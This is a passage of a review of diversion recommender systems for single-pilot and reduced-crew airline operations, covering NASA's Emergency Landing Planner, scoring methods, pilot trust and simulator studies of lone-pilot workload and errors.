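# Decision-support recommender systems for single-pilot aircraft operations: what evaluations have found about pilot performance and trust

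## What the second pilot does and what an adviser would have to replace

Airliners fly with at least two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers and research bodies such as NASA have studied whether one pilot could do the job with help from software and ground staff. Some of that software consists of recommender systems, which rank or propose options and leave the choice to a person. In this field, they usually advise on diversions, which are landings at an airport other than the planned destination, because a crew in trouble may have to compare many airports quickly. How far such a system could make up for a missing pilot depends on what that pilot does.

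### Two pilots and a heart attack

Airlines divide cockpit work into two roles. The pilot flying controls the flight path, usually through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks and assists the pilot flying and handles most communication. Either the captain or the first officer can take either role, and they commonly swap from one flight to the next.

If a passenger has a heart attack halfway across the Atlantic, cabin crew give first aid, along with any doctor on board, and call the cockpit if the passenger does not improve. *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* (Roelen, 2023) breaks this event and about two dozen others into tasks, and compares a normal crew with a pilot who is alone in the cruise while a colleague sleeps. The table combines the tasks that a heart attack and a change of route would create.

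| Task | Two pilots in the cockpit | One pilot alone in the cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the flight path | Pilot flying | Lone pilot |
| Talk to the cabin crew | Pilot monitoring | Lone pilot |
| Help organise first aid | Pilot monitoring | Resting pilot, after waking |
| Watch for hazardous weather | Both | Lone pilot |
| Call air traffic control and note its instructions | Pilot monitoring; pilot flying cross-checks | Lone pilot |
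| Select the new route | Pilot flying; pilot monitoring cross-checks | Lone pilot |
| Decide to land at once | Pilot flying; pilot monitoring cross-checks | Lone pilot; resting pilot cross-checks if fully awake |
| Prepare the aircraft for landing | Pilot monitoring; pilot flying cross-checks | Lone pilot; resting pilot cross-checks if fully awake |

The lone pilot takes over nearly all the work and loses most of the cross-checks. The two remaining cross-checks depend on the second pilot having recovered from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) recommends allowing up to 35 minutes for this recovery, which is a long delay in a cardiac emergency.

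Someone also has to choose the airport. Many airline pilots learn a routine for such choices called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Over the Atlantic, the facts would include the passenger's condition, the aircraft's position and the fuel on board. The options might be Keflavík in Iceland, Shannon in Ireland and Gander in Newfoundland. The crew would weigh the risks and benefits of each, comparing flying time, weather, runway and distance to a cardiac ward, and might not choose the nearest airport. After deciding, they would get a clearance, enter the route and warn the cabin crew. Finally, they would check whether the plan still works, since the weather at the chosen airport may have worsened.

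A second pilot contributes to all six steps, but a recommender bears mainly on two of them, the options step and the risks and benefits step. It can suggest an airport that the pilot had not thought of, but it is less clear whether it can also challenge the pilot's choice. In a crew of two, one pilot can object to what the other proposes. When software makes the proposal, the lone pilot has to check it, with no one else there to check the pilot's own judgement.

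Pilots' unions describe the second pilot's job in similar terms. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 press release from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), the president of the American pilots' union ALPA lists checking each other's work, sharing the load when things go wrong, and taking over from a colleague who falls ill. The unions have jobs at stake, but Roelen's task lists support all three points. A diversion adviser could reduce the workload and might help with some of the checking. It could not take over the aircraft, so flights with a smaller crew would need another safeguard in case a pilot collapsed.

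### Two ways to fly with fewer pilots

Single-pilot operations (SPO or SiPO) would put one pilot on board an airliner for the whole flight. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would keep two pilots on board but leave one alone at the controls during parts of the cruise while the other rests. "Reduced-crew operations" covers both. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires both to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots (an "equivalent level of safety"), but its study could not sufficiently demonstrate this for eMCO in today's cockpits.

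An adviser would have a different job in eMCO than in single-pilot operations. Under eMCO, as Roelen describes it, the autopilot and autothrottle must stay engaged, the pilots brief each other before one leaves, and the lone pilot can call the other back at any time. Rutten and colleagues say the solo stretches would last 120 to 150 minutes. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so eMCO would extend an existing practice considerably. An adviser here would mostly have to help until the second pilot is awake and briefed. In single-pilot operations there is no second pilot to call, so the adviser would also have to help through the approach and landing, when the pilot is busiest.

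Harris (2023), in *Single Pilot Airline Operations*, expects eMCO to suit long intercontinental flights and single-pilot aircraft to suit shorter regional ones. Harris also expects an eMCO crew to get advice from the airline's operations centre, much as crews do now, whereas ground staff might be able to take direct control of a single-pilot aircraft.

Cost is the oldest motive for removing the second pilot. Pilots account for almost 7% of airline operating costs, according to Harris, whose review cites estimates that removing one pilot would cut the cost of a flight by 2–3%, or by about 4% on ALPA's own figures. The review also cites an estimated saving of $1.25 million to $4.38 million per aircraft over 25 years, or $50,000 to $175,000 a year, which is small compared with the salaries of extra ground staff. Harris acknowledges that savings will be significant only if each first officer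 removed from the cockpit requires less than one replacement on the ground.

The other motive is pilot supply. Harris cites a Boeing forecast that airlines would need 612,000 new pilots between 2021 and 2040, and projections of an American shortage of 35,000 to 40,000 by 2035. The Boeing figure measures demand, not a shortfall in recruitment. The argument is more direct for eMCO, because very long flights now carry three or four pilots so that they can rest in turn. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault backed solo cruising, which would let operators fly some of those routes with two pilots.

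### The rules in force

European law still requires two pilots on airliners. Rutten and colleagues summarise the rule as covering commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats and all turbojets, with single-pilot flying allowed only in certain turboprops under conditions. Britain kept the European wording after leaving the Union, and the Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA's) *ORO.FC.200 Composition of flight crew* gives the detail. At night or under instrument flight rules, which airliners normally follow, any turbojet needs two pilots, as does a turboprop with more than nine passenger seats. Other aeroplanes may fly with one pilot if the operator meets the conditions in the CAA's *ORO.FC.202 Single-pilot operations under IFR or at night*, which include extra training in emergency handling, checklists, radio work and use of the autopilot. British amendments that took effect in October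 2025 rewrote the helicopter paragraph but did not change the aeroplane rule.

AVweb reported that EASA was considering limited solo flying as early as 2027, but FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* puts the decision at the end of the decade.

The United States airline rule has no exception for small aircraft. As of February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.385* requires at least two pilots, one in command and one second in command, and bars one person from filling two posts that each require a certificate at the same time. Commuter and charter flights come under *§ 135.99 Composition of flight crew*, which as of June 2026 required a second in command on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. Outside commercial service, whether a second pilot is required depends on the aircraft's certificate and weight. The Federal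 Aviation Administration's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain two-pilot Cessna jets.

### What counts as a recommender

Most of the software that already helps pilots in the cockpit is not a recommender. An alert draws attention to a condition, such as a fuel imbalance, without specifying a response. A checklist sets out fixed steps for a known problem. In Roelen's example of a fuel leak, the typical checklist ends with an instruction to land as soon as possible, and the crew must still work out where.

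Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that warns of nearby traffic and gives the pilots a single instruction, such as to climb, which they must follow immediately. Roelen assumes that aircraft approved for eMCO would have a version that flies the manoeuvre automatically through the autopilot while the pilot only watches.

A recommender suits decisions that have several possible answers and for which the software may lack relevant information. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, describe it as a tool that reduces a very large number of options to a manageable few. The user then chooses among them, using information or preferences that the algorithm does not have. In the heart-attack case, the software might rank airports by distance, weather and runway but have no information that a cardiologist on board thinks the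 patient can last another hour. Dao and colleagues argue that the pilot has to understand the basis of the ranking before choosing from it, because the pilot remains responsible for the flight.

Developers have put recommenders in the cockpit's built-in displays, on a tablet beside the pilot, and at the desk of a ground operator, who supports one or more single-pilot aircraft from a ground station. The location affects how much the tool can explain and who receives its advice. NASA's first cockpit version had so little screen space that it gave its reasons as two-letter codes, while the ground version that Dao and colleagues tested had room for maps and text. But a ground operator isn't flying the aircraft, and has to discuss any recommendation they like with the pilot who is. Results from one setting therefore may not apply to another.

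### Measuring workload, speed and error

Most of the evaluations measure workload, the mental and physical demand of a task, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a trial, the pilot rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a higher number is worse on all six scales.

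There are two ways to turn the ratings into one score. In the original method the pilot also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that mattered more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, and the score is

(sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15.

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, known as raw TLX, which can change the score. If a pilot rates the six scales 70, 10, 80, 30, 60 and 50, the plain average is 50. Weights of 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1 raise the score to about 65, because this pilot gave the most weight to time pressure and mental demand. Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, and there is no agreed score at which workload becomes dangerous.

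Decision time runs from the first sign of trouble to the choice of an airport, though studies differ on exactly when it starts and ends. A short decision time is good when a passenger is dying, but it can also mean that the pilot took the first airport on the list without looking at the others. Error covers missed checklist steps, departures from the cleared route or altitude, and the choice of an unsuitable airport. Judging whether an airport was unsuitable requires a standard, and experts may disagree about that standard in a realistic emergency.

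### Trust, and when it is deserved

Researchers study trust either by asking pilots to rate it, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about the system, or by observing reliance, meaning whether pilots check the advice and whether they follow it. Ratings and reliance can differ. A pilot may report high trust but still check everything out of professional habit, while another may doubt the system but follow it because there is no time for anything else. Dao and colleagues asked how many other airports pilots had considered before accepting the top one, and treated the answer as a clue to trust. It is a reasonable clue, but good training would also lead pilots to look at one or two alternatives.

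The standard account of trust in automation comes from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as the attitude that automation will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by being wrong. They argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the system can perform in the situation at hand. A pilot with calibrated trust might readily accept a ranking in clear weather but look hard at the same ranking when the software's weather data are an hour old. Dao and colleagues use the term transparency for how far a system supplies the information a user needs to build such trust. The system has to give the pilot enough information to avoid guessing, but no more than the pilot has time to use.

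Over-reliance, which some authors call automation bias or misuse, means following advice, or dropping one's own checks, when the advice is wrong or incomplete. For example, the adviser might rank Keflavík first when its data don't yet show that the runway has just closed for snow clearance, and the pilot might turn towards it without asking for the latest report. Under-reliance, or disuse, means rejecting advice that would have helped, as when a pilot passes over a suitable recommended airport because it is unfamiliar and flies the patient another hour to a known one.

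For this reason, a high trust rating is appropriate for a system that is nearly always right but a warning sign for a less reliable one. Counting how often pilots follow the advice can also mislead. Suppose an adviser is wrong 5% of the time, and two pilots each follow its good advice in 95% of cases. One also follows its bad advice in 90% of cases, and the other in only 20%. Overall, the first pilot follows the advice about 95% of the time and the second about 91%. They would look much the same on a questionnaire or in a simulator session of half a dozen flights. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to include flights on which the advice is wrong and count those separately.

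## How a diversion recommender ranks airports

The errors a recommender can make depend on how it calculates its ranking. NASA has published the method behind its Emergency Landing Planner, which it developed between 2007 and 2012 for the crews of damaged aircraft. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) opens with United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 that lost all its hydraulic fluid in 1989, and with it the use of its control surfaces. A flight instructor on board steered it towards Sioux City using only engine thrust, and most of the people on board survived the crash landing. NASA was already testing software that could keep such an aircraft flyable, and the planner was meant to find it somewhere to land.

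### Finding a route to each runway

The planner starts from the aircraft's position, speed, heading and altitude, along with its flight envelope, the range of speeds, bank angles and climb or descent rates at which the crew can still control the aircraft. It then considers every runway within about 150 miles, according to *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017). From high altitude, that can mean hundreds of airports. The planner leaves out fields, roads and water as landing sites. It ranks individual runways, so one airport can appear in the list several times.

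The planner then accounts for obstacles. Terrain is a hard obstacle, which no route may cross. Thunderstorms, icing, turbulence, built-up areas and special-use airspace (such as military training zones) are soft obstacles, which a route may cross with added risk. The planner stores each one as a polygon with a floor and a ceiling, so a route can pass over or under a storm as well as around it.

The researchers' first search method divided the air into blocks a mile square and 1,000 feet deep. The two to three million blocks took too long to search, and the resulting routes zigzagged. Because the planner counts every turn as a risk, the zigzags also distorted the ranking. The 2009 version instead drew straight lines between the corners of obstacles. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2010 simulator experiment for which the planner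 scattered 1,000 points through the airspace and joined each to its 100 nearest neighbours, giving 100,000 possible legs.

The planner then uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the safest chain of legs to a runway. In *Demonstration of the Emergency Landing Planner*, Kurklu, Meuleau and colleagues (2011) explain that the search scores a partly built route by multiplying together the chances of completing each leg so far and an optimistic estimate of the chance of completing the rest of the flight. The estimate assumes a straight path in clear weather, followed by the approach and landing. Because it never understates a route's chances, the search can set aside unpromising routes without missing the best one in the network. The planner produced the whole list in less than six seconds, so it could refresh the list as the aircraft moved or the weather changed.

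### Turning risk into one number

The planner ranks options by expected loss of life, meaning the number of deaths that an option would cause on average, including deaths on the ground. For one leg of the route, the chance of keeping control is

P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(w)^S)^D

where D is the length of the leg in nautical miles, P(stable) is the chance of keeping control over one mile, and S is the severity of the weather from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme). Meuleau and colleagues set P(w), the chance of getting through a mile of light weather, at 0.9. A mile of extreme weather therefore has a success chance of 0.9^5, or about 0.59, even for an undamaged aircraft. A further factor of 0.99 per mile stands for the possibility that the damage gets worse, which favours nearby airports, and each turn lowers the chance again. If B people are on board, the risk of the route is

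Risk(route) = B × (1 − P(route)).

For the approach, the planner also considers cloud and visibility. Cloud has no effect if its base is at least 1,000 feet above the decision altitude, the height at which the crew must either see the runway or climb away. Below that, the chance of success falls linearly to zero at the decision altitude. Visibility has no effect at three miles or more, and below that the chance of success falls linearly to zero at half a mile. If the approach crosses a populated area, the planner counts the residents of a tenth of a square mile along with the people on board, which steers a badly damaged aircraft away from cities.

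The rule of thumb for runway length is 40 feet per knot of touchdown speed, after subtracting the headwind. An aircraft landing at 140 knots into a 20-knot headwind needs 4,800 feet. A damaged aircraft that has to land at 180 knots in still air needs 7,200 feet, so its length factor on a 6,000-foot runway would be 6,000 ÷ 7,200, or 0.83. The planner multiplies this by similar factors for width, speed and crosswind, then adjusts for the airport's emergency services. If the chance of a good landing is 0.9, the expected loss is 10% of those on board where services are good and 19% where there are none.

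In one test, Meuleau and colleagues placed a damaged aircraft over north-eastern Arizona with a line of thunderstorms to its west. The planner ranked runway 03 at Flagstaff first, with a route around the storms. Runway 21 at the same airport was closer and had a better wind, but the aircraft would have had to cross the storms to line up with it. When the researchers shortened the aircraft's range, it could no longer make the detour, and the planner ranked the runways at Winslow first. The planner also ranked Winslow first when they made the aircraft harder to control, because the routes there were more direct.

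The probabilities are too crude to take literally. A factor of 0.99 per mile gives an aircraft only a 37% chance of completing a 100-mile flight, before any allowance for weather. In the model, a cloud base of 700 feet halves the chance of success on a typical instrument approach, although airliners routinely land in such conditions. Meuleau and colleagues wanted only a rough ranking and did not intend to show pilots the numbers, but a poor estimate can change the ranking too. They acknowledged that 0.59 per mile might be too low for extreme weather, and that it makes the planner favour routes that avoid storms but may be longer.

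The 2010 experiment, which used crews of airline pilots in a full-motion simulator, exposed other faults in the model. The model gave too little weight to crosswinds and gusts when the rudder was damaged, and to high touchdown speeds, which can burst tyres. It also left out rough ground near the approach, which the pilots took into account. The largest assumption was that the planner has a correct flight envelope. Engineers can work out the envelope for an engine failure in advance, but not for every kind of structural damage. If the envelope is wrong, the risk figures for all the runways may also be wrong, and the list would not show the error.

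### From damaged aircraft to sick passengers

A sound aircraft with a sick passenger might be able to land safely at dozens of airports, so ranking them by crash risk is of limited use. The planner's successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (2013–2017), was a tool for ground operators handling a wider range of diversions. According to Lachter and colleagues, it also considered medical and maintenance facilities, passenger services, and onward connections. Operators could set limits on runway length and distance, or have the software evaluate the current route or a proposed change to it.

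The successor scores each airport on every factor and combines the scores, weighting the factors according to the type of event. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 13 preset responses, each with its own weights. When the operator selects "medical emergency", distance to a hospital and time to the airport count for more. In the paper's example, the software ranked Cheyenne first because its airport was three nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the runway. An operator who cared more about arrival time could raise that weight and run the ranking again.

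Being able to adjust the weights makes the ranking partly the operator's own judgement. It also gives the operator another thing to get right during an emergency, and a busy operator may well leave the preset weights unchanged.

### A weighted sum, worked through

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, used a simpler method in a diversion assistant that they built for an experiment with professional pilots. It has no route search and no estimate of deaths. Each airport gets a subscore s for each criterion, such as fuel remaining on arrival, and the total is a weighted sum:

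Score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The researchers tuned the scoring by hand. Each subscore is piecewise linear, with a steeper slope below the requirement than above it, so a shortfall lowers the subscore more than an equal surplus raises it.

The following example is invented. A passenger has had a heart attack, and the software compares three airports called Ashby, Benton and Corley. The requirements are at most 40 minutes of flying, a runway of at least 2,000 metres, and at most 20 minutes by ambulance to a cardiac ward. Let m be the margin by which an airport beats a requirement, as a fraction of that requirement, with a minus sign if it falls short. A shortfall counts three times as much as a surplus:

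s = m if m is zero or more; s = 3m if m is negative.

The table gives the facts, with subscores in brackets.

| Airport | Flying time | Runway | Ambulance ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 20 min (+0.5) | 2,200 m (+0.1) | 24 min (−0.6) |
| Benton | 32 min (+0.2) | 2,400 m (+0.2) | 18 min (+0.1) |
| Corley | 44 min (−0.3) | 3,000 m (+0.5) | 8 min (+0.6) |

The ranking depends on the weights. With weights of 0.7 for flying time, 0.1 for the runway and 0.2 for the ambulance ride, Ashby scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.24.

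| Weights (flying, runway, ambulance) | Ashby | Benton | Corley | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.04 | Ashby, Benton, Corley |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | Benton, Corley, Ashby |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −0.31 | 0.13 | 0.41 | Corley, Benton, Ashby |

Moving weight from flying time to the ambulance ride reverses the ranking. With the middle set of weights, Benton ranks first because it is the only airport that meets every requirement. If shortfalls counted no more than surpluses, Benton would rank last with the same weights, behind Corley (0.24) and Ashby (0.18). The extra penalty for shortfalls can therefore matter as much as the weights, and it is harder for a pilot to guess.

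The example also has a flaw that a pilot might spot quickly. The patient needs the shortest total time to the ward, which is 44 minutes through Ashby, compared with 50 through Benton and 52 through Corley. Yet the last set of weights ranks Corley first. The same concern applies to NASA's medical example, where a short ambulance ride from Cheyenne helps only if the longer flight does not use up the time saved.

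Factors that the software does not measure are harder to notice. If the cardiac ward near Corley were full tonight, the scores would not change, and the display would still show an eight-minute ride with no sign of a problem.

The assistant has no traffic data, and Zhang and colleagues built one of their scenarios around this gap, based on a real event. A flight from Egypt is about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes the airport. The assistant recommends Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights bound for Hamburg also need somewhere to land, and in the real event Hanover filled up. Pilots in a focus group raised this problem without prompting and regarded airports along the route, such as Berlin or Leipzig, as reasonable choices.

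Adding traffic as a criterion would help. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a planner that estimates traffic density from historical flight tracks and penalises time spent in congested airspace. This should keep an aircraft in trouble out of the busy arrival routes around Washington, D.C., the test area. However, historical averages would not show that Hanover is filling up on a particular afternoon.

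### What the pilot sees

The cockpit version of NASA's planner showed a ranked list of up to five runways per page, each with its length, distance and direction. Two-letter codes under each entry identified the main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a cloud ceiling close to the minimum, but did not show how serious they were. Selecting an entry drew its route on the navigation display as a dashed line.

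*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) compared three forms of advice from NASA's successor system, with pilots acting as ground operators. The simplest gave the recommended airport and runway, the approach, the runway length and the distance. The second added a probability, such as a 55% chance of completing the approach and landing in current conditions. The fullest also gave written reasons, such as the weather en route or conditions at the runway.

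Sadler and colleagues used a percentage to give the chance of landing at the first attempt. A pilot who doesn't know this might read 55% as a 45% chance of crashing, but a crew that misses the first landing can usually climb away and try again. Lachter and colleagues report that pilots found the system's numerical output misleading, and a later display used descriptions in words. It also showed each factor's score and weight, so that an operator could see why one airport ranked above another.

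Written reasons are easier to understand, but they come from the same model as the ranking. A sentence about good weather and a long runway at Hanover would be true but omit the traffic.

One version of the assistant that Zhang and colleagues tested does not recommend an airport. It runs throughout the flight and marks possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. The marks change when the pilot enters an emergency, so a crosswind of 16 knots may not matter on a normal flight but be highlighted after an engine failure. The airports stay in order of flying time unless the pilot sorts them differently. Zhang and colleagues wanted pilots to reason from the facts to a choice, whereas a recommendation can lead them to start from the answer and look for reasons to accept it. They compared this version with recommendations alone, a combination of the two, and a table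 with neither. The marks still depend on someone's choice of criteria and limits, and a pilot may assume that an airport without any marks has no problems.

### Learned models and language models

In the systems described so far, people wrote the scoring rules. A learned model derives its rules from examples, so its errors depend on what the examples contain.

*HARVIS* (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2022) describes a rerouting assistant for single-pilot operations that uses two approaches. In a less urgent emergency, one set of neural networks predicts the landing runway from an airport weather report, and another predicts the path to it. The researchers trained the networks on past flight tracks and weather reports. In a severe emergency, the assistant instead grows a branching tree of possible paths from the aircraft's position until some reach a runway. In either case, the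 pilot gets a ranked, colour-coded list and can reorder it by changing the criteria.

The networks predict what earlier flights would have done, which is usually sensible but may not suit an aircraft with one engine. They would also keep predicting the usual runway after an airport had closed it, unless another part of the system detected the closure. The training data pair each landing with the weather 30 minutes earlier, so for an airport an hour away, the assistant would have to use an older report than those it was trained on. The path tree does not depend on past flights and finds good routes quickly, but it does not guarantee the best one.

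Another approach is to learn from pilots' choices. For *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026) surveyed 46 participants, who ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. They expanded these to 7,140 scenarios by recombining the airports, and labelled each new scenario by its similarity to the originals. A neural network picked the labelled airport 82% of the time. A model that used simple if-then rules with a fixed range for each factor did so 78% of the time. A third model, whose rules cover curved regions that combine several factors, did so 86% of the time. Quintero Guzman and colleagues prefer the third model as the best balance of accuracy and transparency, though they concede that its rules are hard to interpret.

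These accuracy figures overstate how good the models are. The original scenarios contain 36 airports, and 7,140 is the number of ways to choose three from 36. The test scenarios were therefore new combinations of airports already in the training data. Their labels came from a formula rather than from pilots. The survey also described a fully working aircraft and gave no reason for the diversion, so a model trained on it has no basis for treating a heart attack differently from an engine failure. It would also reproduce any bias that the pilots shared.

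Language models, which generate text from patterns learned from large collections of text, can accept questions in ordinary words and combine information that hasn't been organized into a table. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects language models to the X-Plane flight simulator, where they could, for example, suggest an alternate airport based on the aircraft's system failures and the current weather. Language models make more varied errors than a scoring formula does. They may give a wrong runway length with no sign of uncertainty, or answer the same question differently when it is reworded. Their explanations also may not match how they produced the answer, whereas anyone who has a scoring formula's weights can recalculate its result.

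*PilotBench* (2026) tested 41 language models on predicting an aircraft's next position and attitude from its recent track. The failures included impossible numbers, breaks in time, violations of flight logic and refusals to answer. A correctly formatted answer was not necessarily valid: one small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, kept to the required format but had a validity rate of only 0.7%. Errors were lowest in the cruise and highest in the climb. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the failure rates are probably out of date. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on emergency procedures in a software cockpit. In these procedures, a model can also leave out a step or apply general flying knowledge that does not fit the particular aircraft.

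*PilotBench* favours using a language model to interpret what the pilot wants and specialised software to calculate the physics. In a diversion, the pilot could ask for somewhere with a cardiac ward, and a conventional planner would rank the airports. The arithmetic would be reliable, but the planner would have no information about traffic at Hanover. A language model might mention the traffic, since it is not confined to a fixed list of criteria. It might also raise problems that do not exist, and a pilot alone in the cockpit would have to check every problem it raised.

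## Simulator experiments comparing one pilot with two

A recommender has to make up for what a crew loses without a second pilot. Several research groups have tried to measure that loss by removing one pilot from a simulated airliner without adding anything as a replacement. The lone pilots coped with routine flight, although long stretches of cruise left them bored and sleepy. Failures raised their workload sharply and led to mistakes that a colleague might have caught. But the experiments were small, and crews of two made some of the same mistakes.

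### Routine flight

NASA's Langley Research Center and the FAA ran the most direct comparison. Randall Bailey and colleagues published the main results in 2017, and *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises them. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 pairs, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque with current cockpit equipment. On some flights, both pilots worked normally. On others, one pilot rested in their seat, wearing a device that blocked sight and sound, until the other called them back to duty. On the rest, a captain or first officer flew alone.

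When nothing failed, pilots rated their workload almost as high in a crew of two as they did alone, although a questionnaire at the end of the experiment showed a significant difference. The solo flights covered only the descent and landing, while the two-pilot flights covered the whole trip, so the ratings may not be strictly comparable.

The safety ratings differed much more. Pilots considered routine flight completely or almost completely acceptable with two pilots working or with one resting, but unacceptable with only one pilot on board. Bailey and colleagues think this is partly because a lone pilot would have to handle any later failure without help.

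eMCO would leave cruise, the quietest part of a flight, to one pilot. EASA commissioned two experiments on this arrangement. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which five crews flew an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other seat. The solo stretch lasted two and a half hours for two crews, but the researchers ended it after 67 minutes for the other three.

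The captains rated their workload every half-hour on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means a comfortable, busy pace. Before and during the solo cruise, the ratings stayed at or below 3. Ninety minutes into the full-length stretch, the two captains' average workload had fallen to 1, while their boredom had reached 6 out of 7 and their sleepiness 8.5 out of 9. Several of the captains believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One said that in an emergency, the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the colleague who had just woken up.

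Crews arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep, and the captains could not have coffee or food during the flight. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being alone from the effect of too little sleep. Still, a diversion adviser that appears only when something goes wrong would not help a lone pilot stay alert until then.

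### Failures in a Boeing 737

NASA's experiment also included six failures: unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, a broken generator drive shaft, the loss of both generators, and a runaway rudder trim, which pushes the aircraft's nose to one side. To make the work harder, the researchers disabled the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that can generate electricity in flight.

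Every crew and every lone pilot landed safely, but workload was significantly higher for pilots flying alone than for crews of two or crews with one pilot resting. Werfelman reports that overloaded pilots dropped tasks, some of which became errors. Crews of two used checklists more accurately and held the flight path better. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements, and lone pilots made more than crews with a resting pilot, but Bailey and colleagues had not finished analysing the errors when they published.

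The pilots judged that crews of two could preserve safety through these failures, although they rated the loss of both generators and the runaway trim close to unacceptable even with two pilots. They generally rated the same failures unacceptable with one pilot resting, and completely unacceptable with only one pilot on board. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, examines the loss of both generators, which also disabled the autopilot. Pilots rated both workload and safety in that failure unacceptable for the smaller crews.

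The second pilot helped in several ways. Controlling the aircraft with runaway trim was hard physical work, which two people could share. With the fuel leak, some crews knew they could use uneven engine thrust to help balance the fuel. Some pilots knew that losing the generators would affect cabin pressure, which was not on the checklist. Others knew that Grand Junction, Colorado, had a suitable airport that airlines seldom use. A diversion recommender could have suggested Grand Junction but would have been little help with the rest.

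### The wrong checklist

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) examines one of the six failures in detail. Shortly before the descent, the shaft driving the left generator sheared. The right generator could not carry the whole load, so the aircraft kept switching equipment off. Several warning lights came on, three of which had their own checklists. The most important checklist was for disconnecting the damaged drive from the engine, which prevents further damage and possibly a fire.

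Six crews or pilots faced the failure in each arrangement. Where one pilot was resting, he could return two minutes after the first warning.

| Result | Two pilots | One resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with the right checklist | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ran the right checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Average time to start a checklist | about 100 seconds | 241 seconds | about 100 seconds |
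| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure and did not put on oxygen masks | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Two-pilot crews ran the right checklist in four of six flights, compared with two of six for single pilots. Six flights per arrangement is too few to be sure that the second pilot helped. If crew size made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance more than half the time. The results are better evidence that the mistake is common, since even with two pilots, a third of the crews never ran the right checklist.

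Lone pilots started a checklist as quickly as full crews did, except for one who was too busy flying, talking to air traffic control and dealing with the failures to run any. Pilots with a resting colleague were the slowest to start. All but one of them waited for the colleague to return, then spent time explaining the situation. In this experiment the wait was only two minutes, and the colleague had been awake throughout. A pilot in extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) might also be tempted to wait for a colleague who needs far longer to recover from sleep.

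The cabin lost pressure because the power-saving system kept shutting down the air-conditioning units that pressurise it, and the pilots had to notice and reset them. In one case the cabin altitude reached about 15,400 feet, and the crew, without masks on, took more than three and a half minutes to get down to 10,000 feet. None of the three lone pilots who lost pressure put on a mask, although the rules require one above 10,000 feet. A recommender that ranks airports would not help with this, because the pilot has to attend to the aircraft's systems.

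The failure ruled out the satellite-based approach that the crews had planned to use at Albuquerque, but seven of the 18 flew it anyway: two crews of two, three with one pilot resting, and two lone pilots. Having a second pilot did not visibly prevent this error. Decision-support software that receives the aircraft's fault data could remove a forbidden approach from its list of options, if its designers had included the rule.

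### A sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure

EASA's other experiment was closer to the decision that a diversion recommender is meant to support. In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone until he called the captain back. For 15 minutes after the call, the captain was supposed to watch and listen without acting, as if recovering from sleep.

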